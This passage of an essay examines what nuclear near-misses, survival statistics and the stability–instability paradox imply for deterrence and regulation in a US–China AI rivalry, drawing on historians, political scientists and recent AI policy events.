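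Petrov could not have started a war himself. His superiors would have had to believe the alarm, and Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles notes that the General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's judgement immediately. He argues that Soviet commanders would have questioned it if they had been expecting a surprise attack.

Some made-up numbers illustrate Miles's point. Suppose the satellites give a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and never miss a real attack. Suppose also that only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms always look that small. How worried an officer should be then depends mostly on how likely he thought an attack was before the alarm.

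| Probability of a real attack that night | In a calm year | In a severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 0.0001% | 1% |
| After the alarm | 0.1% | 91% |
| After seeing only five missiles | 0.001% | 9% |

In a calm year the officer can dismiss the alarm without much thought. In the crisis, the same alarm on the same equipment is very probably real. Taking the small number of missiles into account lowers the probability only to 9%, which might not reassure a government with minutes to decide. The Soviet Union and the United States were on bad terms in September 1983, but the General Staff's reaction suggests its officers were much closer to the first column. Dozens of harmless false alarms in quiet years are therefore weak evidence of what one would do in a crisis.

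Petrov also had a good idea of what an American first strike would look like, because strategists had been describing one for more than twenty years. No AI power has a comparable picture of a rival's bid for dominance. An analyst who sees a sudden rise in electricity use at a Chinese data centre cannot reason, as Petrov did about the missile warning, that a real attempt would be bigger.

### Able Archer 83

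Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise to practise its procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the script, the Soviet army invades West Germany with chemical weapons and NATO eventually responds with nuclear strikes. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

The evidence that this was a near miss comes largely from American intelligence. In a 1989 memo, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who had headed US Air Force intelligence in Europe, wrote that a Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". A presidential advisory board then interviewed more than 75 people. It concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive. The 1983 exercise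 also differed from earlier ones in its new message formats and its simulated move through the stages of alert.

Miles thinks the danger of the Able Archer exercise is a myth. He found in archives in the former Soviet bloc that officials there knew the script in advance and expected the exercise to unfold as usual. The Czechoslovak intelligence report gave it barely more than a page. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war, and Soviet officers listened every hour to the channels that would have carried a real order to use nuclear weapons. The KGB's project for predicting an attack, which features in most accounts of the scare, was still at the research stage, and its list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986. The Soviet leadership had held an emergency meeting in September after shooting down a Korean airliner, but did not discuss Able Archer.

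Some Soviet air units did go on alert. Miles's strongest evidence is that the alert ended on November 9, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. A government that feared a disguised attack would have been most frightened then.

When Perroots's memo became public, Miles replied in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021) that Perroots himself had seen too little evidence in 1983 to recommend a higher American alert. He added that establishing what Soviet officials believed requires Soviet-bloc sources, not American guesses.

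This is convincing about the Soviet leaders but less so about the air units, because Miles's best documents come from East Berlin and Prague, and retired Soviet generals had little reason to tell interviewers that they had panicked. The American side has also become harder to check, because in 2025 the State Department removed fifteen pages on the episode, including Perroots's memo, from its published official history. If Perroots was right, the danger lay in how the United States might have reacted. He chose to watch and wait, without knowing how frightened the Soviets might be. Another officer could have put American aircraft on alert, and the Soviets might have taken that as confirmation that an attack was coming.

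Removing Able Archer from the list of near misses would not show that deterrence was safe. In *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's article, Torigian (2021) asks how much "kindling" there was in 1983 and how strong a "match" the exercise was. Able Archer was an annual exercise that the Soviets understood, so it was a weak match, and the fact that it did not start a war reveals little about how dangerous conditions were that year. Torigian thinks Petrov's alarm is arguably more revealing.

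If Miles is right, Soviet leaders stayed calm because they had a well-placed agent and were listening to the right radio channel. American AI companies have strong reasons to keep Chinese agents out, but a rival that cannot see what a laboratory is doing may become alarmed even when the laboratory is doing nothing unusual.

### Thirteen escapes out of thirteen

Somebody or something prevented nuclear war in all thirteen incidents on the Chatham House list, but that record is weaker evidence for deterrence than it may seem. If each incident had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all thirteen would be 51%. At 10% each, it would be 25%. The usual statistical standard rejects any figure that would have made the actual outcome less than 5% likely, which here excludes only an average risk above about 21% per incident.

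Lewis and colleagues warn that their thirteen cases may be a small fraction of the total. If there had been 100 such incidents and no war, the highest average chance of war per incident consistent with the record would fall to about 3%, which would help the defenders of deterrence in one respect. But the total danger over the whole period would be no smaller, because there would have been more incidents that could have led to war. It is simpler to count years instead of incidents.

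### What survival can prove

If the risk of nuclear war is p in every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The nuclear rivalry lasted 42 years, from the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 to the Soviet collapse in 1991. By 2026, 77 years had passed since that test. The table also covers the next 100 years.

| Annual risk | No nuclear war in 42 years | In 77 years | In 100 years |
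|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| 1% | 66% | 46% | 37% |
| 2% | 43% | 21% | 13% |
| 5% | 12% | 2% | 0.6% |

If the risk of nuclear war had been 2% every year, the chance of reaching 1991 without one would have been 43%, so that outcome would not have been surprising. Even the full 77 years without a nuclear war rule out only constant risks above about 3.8% a year, at the same 95% level as before.

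Survival is still some evidence that deterrence worked. Imagine someone in 1949 who thinks deterrence is equally likely to be good, with a 0.1% annual risk of nuclear war, or bad, with a 2% annual risk. After 42 years without nuclear war, she should put the probability that it is good at 69%, because the chance of avoiding war for that long is 96% if deterrence is good and only 43% if it is bad. After 77 years, she should put it at 81%. Someone who started out confident in either view would change their estimate much less.

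The risk surely varied from year to year. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If the risk was one in three in 1962 and 0.1% in each of the other 41 years, the chance of reaching 1991 without nuclear war was 64%, almost the same as with a constant 1% annual risk. Nearly all the danger would have come from a single crisis. A government applying this to AI should focus more on avoiding such crises than on maintaining its threats in ordinary years.

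A 90% chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century requires an annual risk of no more than about one in 950, and a 99% chance requires no more than about one in 10,000. The historical record is too short to confirm that any system is that safe, because ruling out a risk above one in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level would take about 30,000 years without nuclear war.

The US Army once tried to set such a limit, though for accidental explosions, not war. Lewis and colleagues report that in 1955 an Army office suggested that the acceptable chance of a bomb going off by accident in the United States was one in 100,000 a year for a hydrogen bomb and one in 125 for an atomic bomb. At one in 125 a year, the chance of at least one explosion in a century is 55%.

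When an accident is too rare to measure directly, engineers break it into steps and estimate how likely each step is. Martin Hellman, who has argued for applying this method to deterrence, says it is harder there than in a power station because a cooling pump either works or has failed, while crises vary in seriousness. If a dangerous incident happens every five years, one in 20 falls during a grave crisis, leaders misread one in 10 of those, and half of the misreadings lead to war, the annual risk of war is 0.05%. Doubling the last three probabilities raises the risk to 0.4%, and nobody knows the numbers to within a factor of two. The method is more useful for showing which step to work on than for estimating the total risk.

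For AI, the record will be even shorter. Ten years of mutual threats against data centres without a war would rule out only risks above 26% a year. The threats could also do more harm than good while appearing to succeed. If they added one percentage point to the annual risk of nuclear war, the added risk over a decade would be almost 10%. Supporters of MAIM would have to show that the threats cut the chance of an equally terrible AI disaster by at least as much.

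### Whether the Long Peace is a trend

The calculations so far treat nuclear war as a single event that never happened. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, instead studied past wars between states. His *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) uses a standard list of 95 such wars from 1823 to 2003, with the number of soldiers killed in each.

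Clauset measured how often wars began, about once every two years, and how their death tolls varied, with most fairly small and a few enormous. He then used a computer to simulate many histories in which neither pattern changed. Quiet periods like the one after the Second World War appeared quite often in these histories, and periods as violent as the decades before it were not unusual either.

A rough version of the test counts only the deadliest quarter of the wars, those with more than about 26,000 battle deaths. There were 24 of them in 181 years, so at a constant rate we would expect eight or nine in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003. There were five. If large wars start at random and at a constant rate, about 15% of 64-year periods would have five or fewer. Clauset found that the postwar pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend.

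This doesn't show that nothing changed after 1945. Large wars are so rare that even a substantial improvement would take generations to detect. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), Céline Cunen and colleagues looked at the full range of death tolls, not mainly the largest, and found signs that wars had become less deadly from about 1950. Clauset's list also covers all states, whereas Gaddis's Long Peace was about the great powers. But great-power wars are rarer still, so restricting the test to them would leave even less data.

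Clauset's result makes it unlikely that AI powers will compete in a peaceful world. Even at the lower postwar rate, the chance of at least one large war somewhere in the next twenty years is close to 80%. During such a war, the governments involved would be interpreting ambiguous signals about each other's AI under conditions similar to those in the second column of Petrov's table.

### Only survivors can ask

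Another reason to be careful with a record of survival is that if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to notice that deterrence had failed. Any historian who looks back on the nuclear age will therefore find that it has not ended in extinction, however dangerous it was.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that it casts an "anthropic shadow" over the past, hiding the kinds of disaster that would have left no one to observe them. On this view, survival is no evidence of how well deterrence worked. The woman who thought good and bad deterrence equally likely in 1949 should still give each a 50% chance in 1991, because she could only have found herself alive in either case.

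Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), rejects this reasoning. If 1,000 planets each go through a Cold War, 500 with good deterrence and 500 with bad, about 479 of the first group and 214 of the second are still at peace after 42 years. Someone who knows only that she lives on one of the peaceful planets should think it 69% likely that hers had good deterrence, the same figure as before. The philosopher John Leslie made a related point with a story about a prisoner whose firing squad all miss. The prisoner would be right to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have lived to see any other outcome.

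The dispute matters less for the Cold War than for a disaster that would leave no survivors. Most nuclear wars would have left many people alive, especially in the southern hemisphere, and some survivors would have written histories. If half of humanity survives a nuclear war, even someone who accepts the shadow argument should move from 50% to about 62% after 42 years of peace. The shadow argument also doesn't apply to counts of false alarms, because people didn't have to survive a war to record them.

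A more ordinary selection effect may matter just as much, because the people who teach and write about nuclear crises all learned from crises that ended well. Pelopidas calls this a "survivability bias" in scholarship. His 2017 article *The unbearable lightness of luck* traces how failures to learn from past crises lead to overconfidence in governments' ability to control the next one. He thinks some of the causes are especially acute in France. Secrecy also encourages overconfidence. The Soviet navy's commanders kept quiet about B-59 for almost forty years, so analysts drew lessons from October 1962 without that information. But there is also a bias in the other direction, because stories of near-catastrophe spread further than archival articles explaining that nuclear war was not close. That may be why Able Archer is famous.

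The shadow argument is stronger for superintelligence, because the worst outcomes might leave nobody to learn from them. If the danger has been small so far and is about to grow, several years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety on either philosopher's view. Records of smaller failures would be much more useful, so laboratories have good reason to report them even when they cause no harm.

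### Whether nuclear weapons mattered at all

The political scientist John Mueller argues in *The Stupidity of War* (2021) that there was seldom much danger of a major war after 1945, and that nuclear weapons were "substantially irrelevant" to the peace. In his view, people in developed countries had come to see war between states as stupid. He therefore rejects an assumption that both sides of the argument about luck usually share, that something had to hold the superpowers back.

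Mueller dates the change in attitudes toward war to the First World War. Before 1914 it was easy to find serious European and American writers who called war noble, cleansing or progressive, and peace corrupt and effeminate. After 1918 such people became very rare. He doesn't think the war's destructiveness explains this, because earlier wars had killed a larger share of the population without turning anyone against war as an institution. Mueller compares the change to the end of duelling. Men still quarrelled as much as before, but they stopped seeing a duel as a sensible way to settle a quarrel.

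Mueller argued that nuclear weapons added little to deterrence because the prospect of repeating the Second World War was already frightening enough. In a 1988 article, he compared a repeat of that war to jumping from a fifth-floor window and nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor one. The second jump is worse, but people who are reasonably content with life will not make either.

The obvious objection to Mueller's argument is Hitler, who started a second world war twenty years after the first. Mueller answers that almost nobody else in Europe wanted one, and that it probably would not have happened without Hitler. If he is right, general aversion to war did not protect Europe from one determined leader, which is the case deterrence is supposed to cover. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a year after Mueller's book appeared, raises the same difficulty. His supporters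 can reply that the invasion was an exception and that most of the world condemned it. Supporters of deterrence can point out that Russia attacked a country without nuclear weapons and has avoided a direct war with NATO.

Mueller's best evidence is that wars between states became rare even where nobody had nuclear weapons, although many more independent countries could have fought one. Nuclear deterrence can't explain that, but it could still explain why the superpowers were so careful in Berlin and Cuba. Statistical comparisons of nuclear-armed rivals with other pairs of states help only a little, because there have been so few such rivals.

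If Mueller is right, the near misses look less dangerous, because officers who believe that nobody wants a war will tend to treat an alarm as false, as Petrov's superiors did. But it would also mean that the weapons prevented nothing, and that both countries ran the risks of B-59's torpedo and NORAD's phantom missiles for no benefit.

Mueller's view is also the least encouraging for anyone who wants deterrence between AI powers. It implies that threats to sabotage data centres would copy a part of the Cold War that did not matter. In his account, what mattered was an aversion to war, and there is no similar general aversion to winning an AI race. Many politicians and investors describe the race as necessary, heroic and good for progress, which is roughly how the European writers Mueller cites described war before 1914.

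## Whether the safeguards can be copied without the rivalry

Suppose that second-strike forces, treaties and hotlines did help to prevent a nuclear war. A government might want to copy them for AI while avoiding militarism at home and proxy wars, in which rival powers arm or direct local parties instead of fighting each other. That is possible only if the safeguards could have existed without the militarism and proxy wars. Otherwise, anyone who copies the safeguards should expect similar harms.

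### How safety can license violence

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the best-known reason to expect a price. "Stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance," he wrote, in a line quoted by Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*. This is the stability–instability paradox, and its reasoning has four steps:

1. Both sides have nuclear forces that would survive a first strike, so starting a nuclear war would be suicidal for either.
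2. A threat to start one over something small is therefore hard to believe.
3. Each government knows that the other is in the same position.
4. A government that wants something small can use limited force, or arm somebody else, with less fear that the fight will turn nuclear.

Snyder thought the Soviet Union could attempt "a range of minor ventures" with "impunity", according to *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*.

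Making each crisis safer can increase the total danger if it makes governments more willing to fight. In a made-up example, a government would gain 10 from a small war and lose 1,000 in a nuclear one. If the small war has a 2% chance of turning nuclear, the expected loss is 20, so the government does not fight. If better-protected missiles cut that chance to 0.5%, the expected loss is only 5, so it fights. After six such wars, the chance that at least one has turned nuclear is about 3%. Without the better-protected missiles, the government would have fought none of these wars and run none of this risk.

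The political scientist Robert Jervis doubted that leaders whose missiles were safe from attack would so readily turn to aggression. He argued in 1984 that a challenger could not be sure that "the situation would remain under control". This is Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, as the challenger sees it. If leaders believe that any fight between nuclear powers might escape their control, protected missiles won't make them feel free to start one.

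The paradox also explains only why a government might dare to fight, not why it would want to. Britain and France could destroy each other's cities, but neither has used that mutual threat as cover for a war against the other.

### Two readings of the same record

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested the paradox statistically and concluded that it was real. He compared pairs of countries year by year, using a standard list of militarised disputes that range from threats and shows of force to war. When both countries had nuclear weapons, the odds of war fell steeply, but the countries took more risks in smaller disputes. When only one had them, disputes and wars were both more likely.

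Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, then doctoral students at MIT, reran his analysis with the data and code he had deposited with the journal. They got the same results, but found that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million (Bell and Miller 2013). Their article *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) contrasts its findings with earlier work that estimated nuclear pairs to be about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using methods they considered more suitable and data from 1945 to 2000, they found no significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear pairs, either in wars or in smaller clashes.

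The disagreement about smaller clashes is over what to compare nuclear rivals with. Suppose two rivals had a dispute in three years out of ten, both before and after they got the bomb, while ordinary pairs of countries had a dispute in one year out of a hundred. The nuclear rivals would have disputes thirty times as often as ordinary pairs, but no more often than they did before. When Bell and Miller accounted for how much each pair had fought before both had nuclear weapons, the extra conflict disappeared.

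Their result does not show that nuclear weapons make no difference, because there is so little to go on. Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010 contain 44 nuclear pairs and 1,115 years in which both members of a pair were armed. If ordinary pairs went to war in one year out of 5,000, there would be an 80% chance of no war at all in 1,115 years, even if the weapons had no effect. The conflict is also very concentrated. Twenty-five of the 44 pairs had none. By a rough calculation from the published averages, about 85% of it, weighted by severity, came from five pairs:

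- India and Pakistan
- the United States and China
- the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia
- the United States and Pakistan
- the Soviet Union, later Russia, and China

An average over all 44 pairs is therefore mostly a statement about a few old enemies and their particular quarrels.

Bailo and Goldsmith object that both earlier studies also used irrelevant cases. A pair such as Tanzania and Turkey, which has no reason to fight, reveals little about what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith instead built an artificial twin for each of three nuclear pairs by blending other pairs of countries to match the real pair's level of conflict before both were armed. India and Pakistan became more violent than their twin once both were armed. China and India did not, nor did North Korea and the United States, although the North Korean data covered only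 a few years. In E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox*, Bailo and Goldsmith call the evidence for the paradox "very flimsy".

### What held India back

India and Pakistan had fought three wars by the time both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The Kargil war followed a year later, and then crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025 (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026). At Kargil, Pakistani forces crossed the line that divides Kashmir and seized Indian positions. India drove them back without crossing the line.

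Scholars disagree about why India held back. Paul Kapur relies on India's army chief at the time, who said that political leaders wanted international support. Šumit Ganguly replies that an Indian government facing an angry public and an election was unlikely to put foreign opinion first, so it must have feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith think the evidence cannot settle the question.

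Even if Ganguly is right, the case does not quite fit Snyder's theory. In a model by the political scientist Robert Powell, Pakistan can risk a small attack because a large Indian reply might lead to nuclear war. Without that danger, India could win with its much stronger army. In Powell's account the violence comes from too little nuclear stability, so more secure forces might make South Asia calmer, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts.

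None of these tests is quite right for the superpowers, who mostly fought through others. Counting disputes between Washington and Moscow misses much of what happened in Angola. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found such conflict significantly more likely between two nuclear-armed states. They think earlier studies disagreed because those studies had left it out. In *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast episode based on the article, indirect conflict includes proxy war, covert action and cyber operations.

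This is the best statistical evidence that nuclear peace led to proxy wars. But countries able to build nuclear weapons are often rich enough to arm rebels on other continents, so the correlation may partly reflect their wealth and ambition. If the finding holds, two governments that made it too dangerous to bomb each other's AI data centres might put more effort into hacking them.

### Détente and intervention

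The 1970s offer a test, because the superpowers were then building many of the safeguards people now want to copy. Their talks on limiting missiles opened in November 1969. In September 1970 President Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Salvador Allende, a socialist who had just won Chile's presidential election, from taking office. The attempt failed, and the agency spent the next three years funding Allende's opponents. Nixon signed the missile agreements in Moscow in May 1972, along with a statement of principles in which both governments renounced attempts to gain an advantage at the other's expense. Chile's armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973.

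In July 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The next day President Ford approved secret American aid for the war in Angola. In June 1979 President Carter signed the SALT II missile agreement, and about two weeks later he approved non-lethal aid to rebels fighting Afghanistan's communist government. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December.

The safeguards clearly did not end intervention, but it is harder to show that they encouraged it. The American-backed coups in Iran and Guatemala came when the United States had about ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union and the balance was far from stable. Soviet behaviour fits Snyder's argument better, since Moscow became much more active in Africa after it had caught up in missiles. By then, though, it had also acquired the ships and transport aircraft it needed to operate there. Proxy wars continued in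 the early 1980s, when détente was over and the nuclear danger seemed to be growing. Intervention went on in all three periods, which suggests that its main cause was the rivalry.

One episode is better evidence that the safeguards could be separated from the rivalry. In the winter of 1975–76, Congress cut off money for the American intervention in Angola. The side that Washington opposed won the first round of the war, but American missiles were as safe as before and the talks on limiting them continued. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, by contrast, did harm arms control. Carter responded by asking the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II treaty, and the Senate never voted. Someone who cared only about nuclear safety would have had good reason to oppose both interventions.

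### Rules the superpowers did not start

If the safeguards had been purely a product of the rivalry, only the rivals could have produced them. Several came from elsewhere.

In 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, began asking the United Nations to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. The United States was reluctant at first, partly because it wanted to be free to share weapons with its allies. Aiken raised the proposal again each year, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted his resolution, which became the basis of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The identical drafts of the treaty that the superpowers presented in 1967 contained no binding promise to negotiate disarmament, but Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons pressed for one and got it.

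Mexico had by then led a more ambitious project, a ban on nuclear weapons throughout Latin America. Five of the region's presidents called for the ban after the Cuban crisis showed that the region could become a nuclear target. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations, which produced the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Tlatelolco treaty set up its own agency, and all five nuclear powers of the time eventually promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.

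Public pressure helped end atmospheric testing. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to tests. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Parents in St Louis sent their children's milk teeth to researchers, who measured the radioactive strontium in them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years from late 1958, and in 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

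These campaigns succeeded where the superpowers also had something to gain. Neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and the test ban still allowed underground tests, so both could go on designing weapons. They did least to keep their promise to negotiate disarmament, which would have required them to give up the most. Regional rules also did not protect countries from the rest of the Cold War. Chile had signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons in Latin America, six years before the 1973 coup. Small states and ordinary people could therefore obtain safeguards without joining the rivalry, but they could not end it.

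Smaller countries are making rules for AI too. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, mentions a binding convention adopted by the Council of Europe in 2024, a continental strategy from the African Union and a planned AI safety network in South-East Asia. The paper also warns that talk of a cold war could force such countries to choose a side. Some of them are better placed to resist than Ireland was, because the Netherlands and South Korea supply equipment and parts that the AI industry could not easily replace, whereas Aiken had nothing the superpowers needed. But a regional treaty would protect them less than it protected Latin American countries, which could keep missiles off their soil, because it cannot keep out a model that anyone can download.

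### China as an argument against rules

The other risk of the Cold War rivalry was militarism at home. For AI, the closest test of this risk so far is whether talk of a race with China crowds out regulation.

Companies and officials have used the rivalry with China to argue for fewer restrictions on AI developers. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies lost the right to use copyrighted works. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state laws that burden AI developers, partly for the sake of American dominance in AI. It also proposed protections for children. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) reports that in August Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that obstacles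 to building data centres and power supplies endangered national security. The article describes the new Cold War as a way of protecting Silicon Valley from democracy.

Jacobin's own account makes the motive look less fixed. During President Trump's first term, many technology companies worried that they would lose customers if the US broke with China, and chip makers later lobbied hard against export controls. The industry has cited the rivalry when doing so helped remove rules and played it down when the rivalry threatened sales. This ordinary lobbying would probably continue with a different argument if relations with China improved.

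He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications on the "AI cold war", along with major policy documents. The critics among them mainly complain that the phrase exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology and defence companies, and damages cooperation on research and regulation. Some think companies use it to avoid rules on competition, privacy and accountability. The review is a useful summary of the debate, but it can't show how much regulation the rhetoric prevented. Critics often infer the effect from who benefits, and a search for "AI cold war" is likely to find many publications written to object to the phrase.

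Liu and Widder's *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) describes how the argument can sustain itself. People use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the spending and restrictions as proof of the race. The paper's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, trained on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. A US House committee took the model's success as evidence that the controls had gaps, while Chinese state media took it as evidence that controls could not hold China back. Although R1 had been cheap to train, American officials responded by calling for faster construction.

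Belief in the missile gap fed the nuclear arms race in a similar way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* applies that lesson to AI. It cites a warning from the AI researcher Missy Cummings that progress in AI is fairly easy to fake, so a country might race to match an ability its rival does not have. Satellites eventually disproved the missile gap, but a false claim about an algorithm could last much longer.

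### Rules that went ahead

The record of the past two years does not fit the simple claim that race talk prevents regulation.

| Measure | How the rivalry came into it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Supporters said that differing state rules would help China | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| California and New York laws on frontier AI, 2025 | Opponents said that state rules would hold American companies back | Both passed, with milder terms than their sponsors first wanted |
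| Controls on chip exports to China | The rivalry was the main reason for them | In force, and tighter since November 2026 |
| Dialogue and incident channel with China, 2026 | Each side feared an accident involving the other | Agreed in September |

New York's governor signed the state's law in December 2025, days after President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal government has also acted against American companies, as in the shutdown of two leading models in June 2026.

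China also fits the theory poorly. Its government began a harsh campaign against its technology companies after Jack Ma, the head of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in 2020. Jacobin puts the losses at $2 trillion. China was competing with the United States throughout. The campaign was more about political control than safety, but it shows that a government in a race can still restrain its companies when it wants to.

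The table suggests that the rivalry influences which rules governments adopt. The rivalry has produced controls on what China can buy and a channel for avoiding accidents. It has not stopped American states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. No government has limited how capable a model its own companies may build, which is the measure a race would discourage most. The arms control of the 1970s similarly made the competition safer but left each side free to keep improving its weapons.

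Other explanations are possible. Limits on capability are expensive and hard to define, and many politicians would oppose them even if China did not exist. The European Union is a partial comparison because it is not one of the two leading rivals. It passed a much broader AI law than the United States has, but He and Heeks report that parts of that law now face an uncertain future. Observers blame complaints from European companies, a new emphasis on innovation and pressure from Washington. Commercial competition seems able to weaken rules even where there is no cold war.

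### Evidence that would settle it

For the Cold War, the most useful evidence would be a count of proxy wars and covert operations by the same pairs of rivals before and after both had secure second-strike forces. Most existing tests measure only whether countries had the bomb, while Snyder's claim was about how safe they felt. Records of meetings could also help show whether Soviet or American officials approved an intervention because they thought nuclear war had become unlikely, as the paradox implies, or would have gone ahead anyway.

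For AI, sudden scares offer a rough test of whether race talk crowds out regulation. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 and that of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 both made the race look closer almost overnight. If race talk does crowd out regulation, bills should fail or lose their strongest provisions more often in the months after such releases. In one small example, California's governor vetoed a demanding AI safety bill in September 2024, before DeepSeek's release, and signed a milder one a year later. The scare did not prevent a law, though it may have made a stronger one harder to revive. With only two such events, a researcher would need to compare many bills across many states and check which ones opponents attacked by citing China.

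A third test is what the leading country does with its lead. In May 2026 Anthropic argued for policies that would keep the United States 12 to 24 months ahead of China. The company would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but a lead could also allow time for caution. If the United States were 18 months ahead and wanted to stay at least 12 ahead, it could spend six months testing a dangerous model and repairing the software that the model could attack. If it were only 12 months ahead, it would have no time to spare. Supporters of a lead should therefore say in advance how much of it they would give up, and for what. If American laboratories gain a comfortable lead and still release each model as soon as it is ready, the lead will not have improved safety.
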